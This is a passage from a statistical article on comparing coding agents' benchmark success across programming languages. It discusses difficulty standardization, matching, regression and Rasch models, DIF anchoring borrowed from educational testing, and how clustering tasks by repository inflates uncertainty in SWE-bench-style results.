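| Original SWE-bench | 25 / 53 / 22 | +1.3 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal sample | 13 / 43 / 44 | −1.4 |

The hard group has only 45 tasks, and PAUSE's lead there comes from four of them, so this isn't strong evidence that PAUSE is better on hard tasks. The same calculation can compare two languages. If an agent does equally well in Python and Java on easy tasks but much worse in Java on hard ones, the gap will look small when weighted by Python's mix of easy and hard tasks and large when weighted by Java's, and each result is correct for its own mix.

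The difficulty mix of the Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified isn't typical of Python work either. OpenAI kept as many of the tasks rated as taking over an hour as it could and drew the rest at random. Even so, their share fell from 22% of the original sample to 9% of Verified, because so many failed the checks on issue clarity and tests. A company comparing agents for its own codebase should use the difficulty mix of its own tasks as the reference.

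### What differs within a stratum

Tasks with the same rating can have very different success rates for reasons unrelated to the language. OpenAI compared agents' scores on the original SWE-bench and on SWE-bench Verified within each difficulty group. The language, the raters and the rating question were the same, yet agents scored higher on Verified within individual groups, most clearly in the two easiest. OpenAI attributes this to the removal of impossible tasks. If one language's tasks have more unfair tests than another's, a similar difference between the languages would appear within every group, and standardizing by difficulty wouldn't remove it.

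Training data may also give Python an advantage at every level of difficulty. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, models are more likely to solve problems that were in their training data. Brand and Denain report that nearly half of the Python tasks come from Django and that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so the tasks have had many chances to appear in training data. A human time estimate can't account for this, because it describes how long the fix would take someone who hasn't seen it.

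The difficulty groups are also wide. A medium task can take from 15 minutes to an hour, and one language may have more tasks near the upper end. The hard group has no upper limit. Three of the 45 hard Python tasks (7%) are estimated to take over four hours, compared with six of the 44 hard tasks in the SWE-bench Multimodal sample (14%). Narrower groups would reduce this problem but leave fewer tasks in each, and even with three groups, JavaScript has only 10 easy tasks.

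Standardization can also remove too much, because time estimates that already include Rust's delays take out part of the language effect.

### Matching on several features

Researchers can try to make the tasks more alike by matching on several features at once. For each Rust task, they look for a Python task with the same rated difficulty and a similar patch size, number of files, repository size, issue clarity and test quality. They discard any task without a match, then compare the agent's success across the pairs.

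The number of feature combinations grows quickly as features are added. Six features with three levels each produce 729 combinations, more than the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A common shortcut is to pair tasks with similar propensity scores instead of matching every feature separately. Here, a task's propensity score would be the estimated probability that it is in Python, given its features. But if most Python tasks have tiny patches and most Rust tasks have large ones, nearly all the scores will be close to 0 or 1, and few tasks will have a partner in the other language.

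When overlap is poor, the matched gap applies only to the tasks that have partners. Suppose only 20 of 100 Rust tasks, all unusually small, have a Python partner. The agent resolves 12 of these 20 tasks and 13 of their partners, so the matched gap is five points. It resolves only 10 of the other 80 Rust tasks. Because those 80 have no comparable Python tasks, the benchmark can't show whether the agent failed most of them because of Rust or because they were harder. A study that uses matching should therefore report how many tasks it dropped and how they differed from the ones it kept.

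The same problem is harder to see when scores are standardized by three difficulty groups. Every language has some tasks in each group, so the formula always produces a result, even when the easy Rust tasks and the easy Python tasks have little in common.

It is also hard to know which features to match tasks on. Al-Haque and Johnson predicted success in Python using features that include size, how evenly the edits are spread over files, and how many files in the repository share a name. Matching on patch size alone would be a poor substitute, because the short-patch tasks that Mehtiyev and Assunção compared were at opposite extremes of difficulty.

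### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Published comparisons of coding agents across languages seldom control for rated difficulty. *Multi-SWE-bench* reports the necessary rates but doesn't standardize them. *PAUSE* breaks down results by difficulty for SWE-bench Verified and by language for SWE-bench Multilingual, but not by both together. On the Multilingual tasks, the PAUSE method increased the number of solved Ruby tasks by 14 but reduced the number of solved Rust tasks from 19 to 16 out of 43. Without difficulty ratings, readers can't tell whether the Ruby tasks were simply of a kind that the method handles well.

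Stratification is more developed in comparisons between agents. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, studied 7,156 pull requests by five agents and compared the share that maintainers merged within each type of task. Overall, maintainers merged 77.9% of pull requests by OpenAI's Codex and 61.6% of those by Cognition's Devin, but Devin led on pull requests that added or changed tests, with 64.7% merged compared with 59.6% for Codex. The researchers excluded any comparison in which an agent had fewer than 10 pull requests of a given type, a minimum that JavaScript's 10 easy tasks in *Multi-SWE-bench* would only just meet. Six of the remaining 64 comparisons were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Differences between repositories and users could still have affected the results.

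Kabir published SWE-bench Multilingual without human difficulty ratings, which is the main obstacle for current models. Claude Fable 5's scores on Verified and Multilingual differ by 8.4 points, but this gap can't be standardized in the same way until someone rates the 300 Multilingual tasks.

A large laboratory could afford to have developers rate the tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual. Oliva and colleagues put the cost of a full human review, including issue clarity and tests, at about $100,000 per 1,000 tasks, or roughly $30,000 for this benchmark. Their automated system costs about $5 per 1,000 tasks and also estimates effort, but they evaluated only its labels for issue clarity and tests. Whoever does the rating should include some SWE-bench Verified tasks in each batch and recruit developers who know both Python and the other language. If these developers rate the Verified tasks as harder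 or easier than OpenAI's annotators did, researchers can measure the difference in standards and correct for it.

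## Regression and item response models

Standardization adjusts for one rating and needs enough tasks in every difficulty group. A regression can adjust for patch size, repository size, issue clarity and rated difficulty together. An item response model needs no ratings, because it estimates each task's difficulty from which agents solved it. Both are good for comparing agents. But when every task exists in only one language, both need a further assumption to estimate how much of a gap the language causes.

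### The language coefficient

Logistic regression predicts the log odds of success. For one agent that attempts Python and Rust tasks, a simple version is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + λ × Rust + γ<sub>1</sub> × log(patch lines) + γ<sub>2</sub> × log(repository size),

where *p* is the probability of success and "Rust" is 1 for a Rust task and 0 for a Python task. The coefficient λ is the difference between the languages for tasks with the same patch and repository size. If λ is −0.69, the agent's odds on a Rust task are e<sup>−0.69</sup>, or about half, of its odds on a comparable Python task. This odds ratio of 0.5 doesn't halve the probability. A task with an 80% chance of success in Python has odds of 4, so the odds in Rust are 2 and the chance of success is 67%.

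With language as its only feature, the regression just reproduces the raw gap, whose sign can depend on the measure. In *LoLBench*, 28 agents passed an average of 46.3% of the fail-to-pass tests in Rust and 31.7% in Python, which would make λ positive. But the best resolved rate was 32.0% in Python and no more than 14.3% in Rust.

Adding a feature can change the odds ratio even if the feature isn't a confounder. In this invented example, half of the tasks in each language are easy and half are hard:

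| | Python | Rust | Odds ratio | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 90% | 75% | 0.33 | 15 |
| Hard tasks | 25% | 10% | 0.33 | 15 |
| All tasks | 57.5% | 42.5% | 0.55 | 15 |

Adding difficulty to the regression lowers the odds ratio from 0.55 to 0.33, even though the difficulty mix is identical across languages and the gap in percentage points doesn't change. A researcher could mistake this drop for evidence that easier Rust tasks had been hiding part of the language effect, so it helps to report both the odds ratio and the percentage-point gap. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which compares pull requests made with and without agents, gives odds ratios along with predicted values and average marginal effects. An average marginal effect is the average change in the predicted outcome when only the feature of interest changes.

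### Scores near the ceiling

An odds ratio of 0.5 lowers a success rate of 50% to 33%, but it lowers a rate of 95% only to 90.5%. A constant language penalty on the log-odds scale will therefore seem to shrink as agents improve. The log-odds scale corrects for this, and it changes the picture of how the gap between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual has developed:

| Model | Verified | Multilingual | Gap (points) | Gap (log odds) |
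|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 43% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 84.4% | 4.2 | 0.36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 86.6% | 8.4 | 1.08 |

In log odds, Fable 5 has the largest gap of the three. But log odds are very sensitive to small changes in the pass rate when it is near 100%. If Fable 5 had failed ten more of the 500 Python tasks, its gap would be 0.72 instead of 1.08.

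Tasks that nearly every agent solves also provide little information about ability. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses the standard measure of how informative a task is, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's chance of success. This measure peaks at 50% and falls to half its peak at about 15% and 85%. At 95% it is about a fifth of the peak, so measuring a log-odds gap equally well would take about five times as many tasks as at 50%. If an agent solves every task in one language, the best-fitting coefficient is infinite. A penalty on large coefficients keeps the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends partly on the penalty.

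Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, but they must be chosen carefully when comparing languages. Ndzomga recommends keeping only tasks that between 30% and 70% of past attempts solved, a rule that preserved the ranking of agents well in most of the benchmarks tested. Applied separately to Python and Rust, this rule would select tasks on which past agents did about equally well in both languages, so it would remove most of the average gap, whatever the gap's cause.

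### Overlap, omitted features and collinearity

Matching reveals poor overlap because some tasks have no partner, but a regression still produces a coefficient. If the Python patches all have fewer than 50 lines and the Rust patches all have more than 100, λ compares the Rust results with predictions for long Python patches that the model extrapolates from short ones. The trend may not continue for longer patches. Al-Haque and Johnson found that, even within Python, logistic regression predicted success much worse than a more flexible model did.

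The language coefficient λ absorbs the effect of any omitted feature that differs between the languages. Suppose that hidden tests with unstated requirements lower the log odds of success by 2, and that they affect 30% of the Rust tasks and 10% of the Python tasks. A regression that omits this feature will underestimate λ by roughly 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4, which would turn equal odds into an odds ratio of about 0.67. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this bias.

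Collinearity means that the features move together, so the data can't show clearly which of them matters. The usual measure is the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1 / (1 − *R*²),

where *R*² is the share of the variation in one feature that the other features explain. If patch length, repository size and build time explain 90% of the variation in whether a task is in Rust, the VIF for language is 10, and the standard error of λ is √10, or about 3.2, times as large as it would be if language were unrelated to them. Al-Haque and Johnson removed features until none had a VIF above 10. That works for redundant measures of patch size, but a study of languages can't drop the language.

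The extreme case is a regression that gives each repository its own baseline. *Testing with Coding Agents* can do this because the same repositories contain pull requests made with and without agents. A repository whose tasks are all in Rust has no tasks in other languages to compare against, so its baseline and the effect of Rust are perfectly collinear. Treating the baselines as random variation between repositories avoids this collinearity, but the precision of λ then depends on how many repositories each language has.

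### The Rasch model

Patch length and repository size are only indirect signs of difficulty. The Rasch model, the simplest item response model, estimates difficulty from the results themselves:

P(success) = σ(θ − β), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

Here θ is the agent's ability and β is the task's difficulty, both measured in log odds, or logits. An agent has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, a 73% chance if its ability is one logit higher, and a 95% chance if it is three logits higher. Software finds the values of θ and β that best fit the table of which agents solved which tasks.

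A task's failure rate is a cruder measure of difficulty because it depends on which agents attempted the task. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses item response models for this reason. A task that half of the weakest agents solve is easier than one that half of the strongest agents solve, and an item response model can be used to estimate this difference if the evaluations share some agents or tasks.

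### Predicting difficulty from a task's features

An ordinary Rasch model can't say anything about a task that no agent has tried. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, combined the model with regression to fill this gap. They used published results from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks in a command-line environment) and GSO (speeding up existing code). The method has three steps:

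1. Fit a Rasch model to the results, which gives each task a difficulty.
2. Describe each task with numbers. Some come from a language model's internal representation of the issue and the solution. Others are ratings by a language model on 15 points, such as how much specialized knowledge the task needs.
3. Fit a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, to predict difficulty from these numbers.

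They then predicted which agents would solve tasks that the regression hadn't seen. The table gives the AUC, for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Prediction based on | Verified | Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's average success rate | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| The agent's ability and the predicted difficulty | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| A Rasch model that had seen all the results | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

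The predicted difficulties close 30% to 54% of the gap between the first row and the last. The last row is a generous upper limit because that model had access to the answers. Predictions were worse for a benchmark left out of training. The best version reached 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro after training on the other three benchmarks. So features capture a good part of difficulty but miss a lot of it, and the missing part could easily differ between languages.

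Using these predictions to adjust a language comparison would raise other problems. One of the 15 ratings is the complexity of the implementation language, so the predicted difficulty of a Rust task may already include some of the effect of Rust. The instructions for rating SWE-bench Pro describe every task as a bug fix in a Python repository, although many of its tasks are in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript. Ge and colleagues say that their experiments are predictive and can't show what makes a task hard.

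They also model an agent's ability as the sum of a language model part and a scaffold part. This predicted the results of new combinations of known models and scaffolds well, with an AUC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified. But the sum gives each scaffold the same effect on every task, so it cannot represent a scaffold that helps in Python and hurts in C#.

### A score as an average over difficulty

If *s*(*z*) is an agent's chance of success on a task of difficulty *z*, its score on a benchmark with *n* tasks is

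score = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *s*(*z<sub>i</sub>*).

Sun and colleagues point out that this formula separates the curve *s*, which is a property of the agent, from the difficulties *z<sub>i</sub>*, which are properties of the benchmark. Standardizing by three difficulty groups is a coarse correction for differences in *z<sub>i</sub>*.

Differences in task difficulty also affect comparisons between models. Suppose model A has an ability of 2 logits and model B an ability of 1. On tasks with a difficulty of 1.5, A solves 62% and B solves 38%, a lead of 24 points. On tasks with a difficulty of −2, they solve 98% and 95%. If the Rust tasks are hard and the Python tasks are easy, A will seem to be especially strong in Rust, although its advantage is one logit on every task.

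Sun and colleagues calculate an upper limit on such distortions. They rescale difficulty from 0 to 1 and measure how far, on average, a benchmark's tasks would have to move along the scale to match the mix of difficulties a user cares about. The error in the gap between two models' scores is at most this distance multiplied by the fastest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. For 10 of the 25 benchmarks they studied, the distance from an even spread of difficulties was at least 0.10.

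Small benchmarks also leave parts of the difficulty scale empty. In a 50-task version of SWE-bench, the five largest gaps between neighboring tasks cover 47% of the range. SWE-bench Multilingual has even fewer tasks per language and probably has similar gaps. An agent could be much worse at Rust than at Python on tasks in one of those gaps, with little effect on its Rust score.

### Why the data can't identify an absolute language effect

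All of this assumes that Python and Rust tasks sit on one difficulty scale. To see the problem, add a language effect to the Rasch model, so that agent *a* attempting task *j* in language *L* has log odds of

θ<sub>a</sub> + λ<sub>L</sub> − β<sub>j</sub>.

Now add any constant *c* to the effect of Rust and to the difficulty of every Rust task:

θ<sub>a</sub> + (λ<sub>Rust</sub> + *c*) − (β<sub>j</sub> + *c*) = θ<sub>a</sub> + λ<sub>Rust</sub> − β<sub>j</sub>.

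The constant cancels, so every prediction stays the same. The results fit equally well whether Rust is no handicap and these tasks are hard, or Rust is a handicap and these tasks are ordinary. Testing more agents or adding more Rust tasks wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because the constant would cancel in each new result too.

The choice of model often goes unnoticed, but it determines how much of the score gap between languages is attributed to language and how much to task difficulty. A Rasch model with one ability per agent sets all language effects to zero, so it attributes the entire average gap to task difficulty. A regression with a language coefficient attributes to language whatever the features don't explain.

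The data can identify relative effects, meaning whether one model loses more than another on the same tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues ran these two models on 60 Python tasks and 60 Go tasks:

| | Python | Go | Change (points) | Change (log odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.1% | 15.0% | −21.1 | −1.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.2% | 17.2% | −10.0 | −0.6 |

Both models do worse in Go, and Opus 4.5 loses about 0.6 logits more than GLM-4.7. The next table shows how the effect of Go depends on how much harder we assume the Go tasks are. For simplicity, we treat all tasks within a language as equally hard.

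| Assumed extra difficulty of the Go tasks | Effect of Go on Opus 4.5 | Effect of Go on GLM-4.7 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 1.2 | 0 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2.0 | +0.8 | +1.4 | −0.6 |

Depending on the row, Go hurts both models, helps only GLM-4.7, or helps both. All three rows reproduce the four scores exactly, and the difference between the models is the same in each. That difference could be chance, since there are only 60 tasks per language. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.6 ± 1.1, treating the four scores as independent.

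A relative effect can have causes other than knowledge of the language. Opus 4.5 might have memorized more of the Python fixes from its training data, which would make its loss in Go look larger. The choice of tasks can also favor one model. *Longtail-SWE* left out tasks that Qwen 3.8 27B solved in all three trial attempts, unless doing so would have left a language with fewer than 15 tasks. The published Qwen scores come from new attempts, but *Longtail-SWE* warns that they may still be biased. If the filter removed more tasks in some languages than in others, it could also make Qwen look weaker in those languages than it is.

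A company choosing between two agents for a Rust codebase needs only their scores on Rust tasks like its own, not an estimate of the absolute language effect.

### The same problem in educational testing

Test designers faced this problem decades ago when checking whether a question was unfair to one group of students. A group might do worse on a question because it knows less about the subject or because the wording puts it at a disadvantage. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when students of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish DIF from "impact" and stress the need to compare comparable students.

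*Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) describes a widely used test for DIF. The analyst sorts students by total score, compares two groups' odds of answering one question correctly at each score level, and combines the results into a single odds ratio. But if many questions are unfair to the same group, the total score is unfair as well, and matching students on it hides the unfairness.

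The algebra for groups of test-takers is the same as for programming languages. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show that a model's predictions don't change if a group's average ability is raised and every question is made harder for that group by a corresponding amount. Bechger and Maris (2014), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, conclude that the data identify only the relative difficulties of questions, so they base their test on pairs of questions.

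For coding agents, the two "groups" are the same agents working in Python and in Rust. The language effect is the average change in their ability between the two languages. A problem would show differential item functioning (DIF) if switching to Rust reduced the agents' success on it unusually much or unusually little.

### Parallel tasks as anchors

Test designers resolve the ambiguity with anchor items, questions they assume to be equally hard for both groups. In the 1970s, the College Board wanted to convert scores between the SAT and its Spanish-language counterpart, which had different questions and different students. In *Equating the Scales of the Spanish-Language Prueba de Aptitud Academica*, Angoff and Modu (1973) took one set of questions in English and another in Spanish, and had each translated into the other language. They tried out both sets, kept the questions that seemed to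 work for both groups, and gave these alongside the regular tests to measure the difference in ability. When Angoff and Cook (1988) repeated this in *Equating the Scores of the Prueba de Aptitud Academica*, the conversions for mathematics agreed well with the earlier ones, but those for the verbal sections agreed less closely.

For coding agents, parallel tasks can be the anchors. Suppose an agent resolves 60% of a set of problems in Python and 50% of the same problems in Rust. On ordinary benchmark tasks, it resolves 60% in Python and 30% in Rust. In log odds, the loss is 0.41 on the parallel tasks and 1.25 on the ordinary ones. If Rust costs the agent the same on both kinds of task, 0.41 of the larger gap is the language effect and the other 0.85 comes from harder tasks. (The figures don't quite add up because of rounding.)

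Estimating the language effect on the parallel tasks themselves does not require this assumption, because the agent attempts the same problem in both languages. Researchers need it only when they apply the estimate to other tasks. For example, short, self-contained problems may make good parallel tasks, but results on them would not include the effect of slow builds in a large Rust repository.

A badly chosen anchor can make fair questions look biased. In an example from Wallin and Huang, three of five questions are fair and the other two are easier for one group, by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If an analyst uses the 0.8-logit question as the only anchor, that group seems 0.8 logits more able than it is, and the three fair questions seem biased against it. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) analyzes a real exam in which one choice of anchor made nearly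 all the questions appear to differ in difficulty between two groups of students, while another left only three with substantial differences.

Translation can change the difficulty of individual questions a lot. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*) studied about 100 language models on mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions translated from English into other human languages. They used as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. Relative to these anchors, 48.3% of the other mathematics problems and 31.8% of the other general-knowledge questions became significantly easier or harder in translation. The average sizes of the shifts were 1.14 and 1.50 logits, respectively. By the Educational Testing Service standards quoted in *Differential Item Performance by Mantel-Haenszel*,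 a shift of 0.64 logits can already count as moderate to large. Measurement error accounts for part of these averages, because they ignore the direction of each shift and so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out.

The models were fairly small, and translating a question into Swahili isn't the same as porting a program to Rust. Still, the result is a good reason to use many parallel tasks instead of a handful, and to check whether a few of them largely determine the estimate. Porting some problems from Python to Rust and others from Rust to Python, as Angoff and Modu did with their questions, would also avoid favoring the original language.

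### Human times and task features

Without parallel tasks, researchers can use human solve times to set the difficulty scale. In *BRIDGE* (2026), Ge and colleagues report that difficulty estimated with an item response model rises linearly with the logarithm of human solve time. If this relationship is the same in Python and Rust, a Python task and a Rust task that each take skilled developers an hour are equally difficult, and any remaining difference in the agent's success can be attributed to the language. As with rated difficulty, the estimated language effect then excludes whatever also makes Rust slower for people. The method also requires developers who are equally good in both languages.

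The remaining option is to assume that the part of difficulty the measured features miss is the same on average in both languages. A logistic regression makes this assumption when its language coefficient is read as a language effect. Researchers cannot check the assumption using tasks that exist in only one language, but they can report how wrong it would have to be to change their conclusion. For example, if the estimated odds ratio for Rust is 0.5, the effect would disappear with Rust tasks 0.69 logits harder than their features predict. That is the difference between a 67% and a 50% solve rate.

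## Too few repositories per language

Two Go tasks from the same project share a codebase, coding conventions, a build and a test suite, so whatever helps or hurts an agent on one will often do the same on the other. For example, Material UI's file list was too long for MagentLess to process, which could affect any of the project's 174 tasks. Because tasks from the same project aren't independent evidence about a language, a subset with hundreds of tasks can provide little evidence about the language if the tasks come from only a few projects.

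### One project can supply most of a language's tasks

The project list in *Multi-SWE-bench* shows how concentrated the tasks are:

| Language | Tasks | Repositories | Largest project (tasks) | Its share | Effective repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 428 | 3 | cli, GitHub's command-line tool (397) | 93% | 1.2 |
| TypeScript | 224 | 3 | Material UI (174) | 78% | 1.5 |
| JavaScript | 356 | 6 | Svelte (272) | 76% | 1.6 |
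| C | 128 | 3 | ponyc, a compiler (82) | 64% | 2.1 |
| Rust | 239 | 10 | clap, a library for command-line programs (132) | 55% | 3.0 |
| C++ | 129 | 5 | nlohmann/json (55) | 43% | 3.2 |
| Java | 128 | 9 | jackson-databind (42) | 33% | 4.4 |

The last column gives the effective number of repositories, which is the number of equally large repositories across which tasks would be just as concentrated. If *n<sub>r</sub>* is the number of tasks from repository *r*, it equals (Σ *n<sub>r</sub>*)² / Σ *n<sub>r</sub>*². Go has the most tasks of any language in the table but the fewest effective repositories. Even Java's figure overstates how varied its tasks are, because three of its nine repositories belong to the Jackson family of libraries and together supply half of the Java tasks.

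This concentration helps explain why benchmarks rank languages so differently. Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-bench Multilingual have no Go projects in common. The clap repository supplies over half of the Rust tasks in Multi-SWE-bench but doesn't appear in SWE-bench Multilingual.

### How much results vary between projects

SWE-bench Multilingual spreads its tasks more evenly. Kabir lists 41 repositories, with four to seven for each language or pair of languages, and none supplies more than 17 tasks. For each language, the table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lowest and highest results among projects with at least five tasks.

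| Language | Overall | Lowest project | Highest project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 25 of 43 | ruff, 2 of 7 | nushell, 5 of 5 |
| Java | 23 of 43 | Lucene, 3 of 9 | Druid, 4 of 5 |
| PHP | 21 of 43 | Carbon, 2 of 10 | Laravel, 9 of 13 |
| Ruby | 19 of 44 | RuboCop, 5 of 16 | fastlane, 5 of 7 |
| JavaScript / TypeScript | 15 of 43 | Babel, 0 of 5 | Vue, 3 of 5 |
| Go | 13 of 42 | Caddy, 2 of 14 | Terraform, 3 of 5 |
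| C / C++ | 12 of 42 | MicroPython, 0 of 5 | Redis, 5 of 12 |

*Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) suggests recalculating an estimate with each group of related observations left out in turn. Here, leaving out a single five-task project can change the top or bottom of the ranking. Without nushell, Rust falls from 58.1% to 52.6% and drops below Java. Without MicroPython, C/C++ rises from 28.6% to 32.4% and overtakes Go.

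Some of this spread is chance, because an agent's results on five tasks would vary a lot even if every project were equally hard. The two most extreme Go projects are Caddy, at 14%, and Terraform, at 60%, and an exact test of the difference between them still gives a *p*-value of 0.08.

### Testing the gap between Rust and C/C++

The largest gap in Kabir's results is between Rust and C/C++, at 29.6 percentage points. If all 85 tasks were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

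√(0.581 × 0.419 / 43 + 0.286 × 0.714 / 42) ≈ 0.103.

Dividing 0.296 by 0.103 gives a *z*-score of 2.9, which corresponds to a *p*-value of 0.004. On this calculation, a gap this large would rarely arise by chance.

The calculation needs a correction because tasks from one repository tend to succeed or fail together. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly. It is the share of the variation in results that lies between repositories, or equivalently the correlation between two tasks from the same repository. If each repository supplies *m* tasks, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

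design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

The 85 tasks come from 13 repositories, or about 6.5 each. With an assumed ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 5.5 × 0.1 = 1.55. The standard error grows by the square root of that, to 0.128, and the *z*-score falls to 2.3. Other values of ρ give:

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Standard error | *z* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.103 | 2.9 | 0.004 |
| 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.113 | 2.6 | 0.009 |
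| 0.10 | 1.55 | 0.128 | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| 0.15 | 1.83 | 0.139 | 2.1 | 0.03 |

Kabir's table implies a ρ of about 0.04 within languages, but with so few tasks per repository, anything from 0 to about 0.15 is plausible. The value may also differ for other agents and benchmarks. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found a much larger intraclass correlation in how long agents' pull requests waited to be merged or closed in 392 repositories. It was 0.39 after accounting for the size of the change, the agent and several features of the repository. This shows that repositories can matter a great deal, but it isn't an estimate for benchmark success, because waiting times depend on maintainers as well as code.

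When repositories differ in size, *m* should be the average repository size weighted by task, because most tasks come from the larger repositories. This raises *m* to 6.9 for Rust and 9.2 for C/C++, and lowers the *z*-score at ρ = 0.1 from 2.3 to 2.2. The adjustment matters far more for Go in *Multi-SWE-bench*, where the weighted average is 369. At ρ = 0.1, the design effect is about 38, so the 428 tasks contain about as much information as 11 independent ones.

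### Correcting for 21 comparisons

Kabir's seven language groups form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. Even if the groups were all equally hard for the agent, at least one pair would have a good chance of looking different at the usual 5% level. Someone who tests Rust against C/C++ because they came first and last has in effect compared all 21 pairs.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. The threshold becomes 0.05 / 21 = 0.0024, which requires a *z*-score of about 3.04. The *z*-score for the gap between Rust and C/C++ is below this even if every task is independent, and far below it if ρ = 0.1.

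*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two less strict corrections. Holm's method loosens the threshold after each significant result, and the Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false discoveries among significant results rather than the chance of making any. With either correction, no two of the seven groups differ significantly, even with the naive standard errors.

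Someone who had planned, before seeing the scores, to compare only Rust with C/C++ wouldn't need this correction. A single chi-squared test of whether the seven rates differ at all also avoids it. That test gives a *p*-value of 0.03 if the tasks are independent and about 0.2 if ρ = 0.1.

The agent may still be better in some of the seven groups than in others. With ρ = 0.1, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between Rust and C/C++ runs from about 5 to 55 points, before any correction for multiple comparisons. A significant gap would be evidence that the agent would also score higher in Rust on other projects chosen in the same way, but the cause could be the language or the tasks.

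### Why the standard corrections struggle

Researchers can use the data to estimate how much results vary between repositories instead of assuming a value for ρ. Several methods do this, and all need more repositories than most language subsets have.

Cluster-robust standard errors add up the errors within each repository before squaring them, so that errors in the same direction reinforce each other. For one language with *N* tasks and an overall rate *p*, the formula is roughly

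standard error = (1/*N*) √( Σ<sub>r</sub> (resolved<sub>r</sub> − *n<sub>r</sub>p*)² ).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors when a benchmark's questions come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with 588 groups of questions, clustering tripled the standard error. For the difference between Rust and C/C++, though, it gives 0.096, slightly less than the naive 0.103. The true correlation between tasks from the same repository may be close to zero, but clustering also tends to underestimate standard errors when there are few groups.

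A dominant repository makes this worse. Suppose an agent resolves 28 of the 397 cli tasks, 2 of the 16 from grpc-go and 2 of the 15 from go-zero. Since cli makes up almost all of the Go subset, its rate is close to the overall rate, and the variation the formula uses is very small. The standard error is 0.5 points, compared with 1.3 points if all tasks were independent. MacKinnon and colleagues describe simulations in which half the data came from one group. As the number of groups rose to 201, tests that should have given a false positive 5% of the time did so almost 50% of the time.

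There is no agreed minimum number of groups. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, cites a standard of about 50 and puts the false-positive rate at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 groups. MacKinnon and colleagues reject any fixed number, because 20 similar groups can be enough while 200 very unequal ones may not be. Rust and C/C++ have 13 repositories between them, including both Redis and Valkey, which began as a copy of Redis.

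A random-effects model gives each repository its own shift in the log odds of success and assumes that these shifts follow a normal distribution. With three to seven repositories per language, the estimate of that distribution's spread is very uncertain. If the estimate is zero, the model returns the naive standard error. Estimating one spread from all 41 repositories in SWE-bench Multilingual would be more stable, but it assumes that the spread is the same in every language.

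A Bayesian version can help by ruling out implausible values in advance. In simulations in *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), only a Bayesian model that allowed for groups produced accurate intervals at every sample size, from 3 to 100 questions. With three repositories, though, the width of the interval depends heavily on the researcher's prior assumptions.

Resampling by repository, also called the cluster bootstrap, draws whole repositories at random with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. *Multi-SWE-bench* has three Go repositories, so each resample has a (2/3)³, or 30%, chance of leaving out cli. The Go scores from those resamples would come entirely from the other two repositories, which supply 7% of the Go tasks.

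A permutation test shuffles the language labels among the repositories and checks how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. Go and C have three repositories each in *Multi-SWE-bench*, so there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Even if every C repository scored higher than every Go repository, the two-sided *p*-value could not fall below 2/20, or 0.1.

Comparisons between agents are easier because both agents can work in the same repositories. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two versions of an agent on SWE-bench Verified and found a 17-point difference in resolved rate. One version did better in six of the 11 repositories and tied in the other five. Resampling by repository gave an interval of 10 to 20 points, but a test that counted only which version did better in each repository gave a corrected *p*-value of 0.0625. A comparison between languages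 can't pair results by repository when each repository is in only one language.

### More repositories or more tasks

Adding tasks from the same repositories soon stops helping. The table assumes a true resolved rate of 50% and ρ = 0.1:

| Repositories | Tasks from each | Total tasks | Equivalent independent tasks | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 42 | 26 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 14 | 84 | 37 | 8.3 |
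| 12 | 7 | 84 | 53 | 6.9 |
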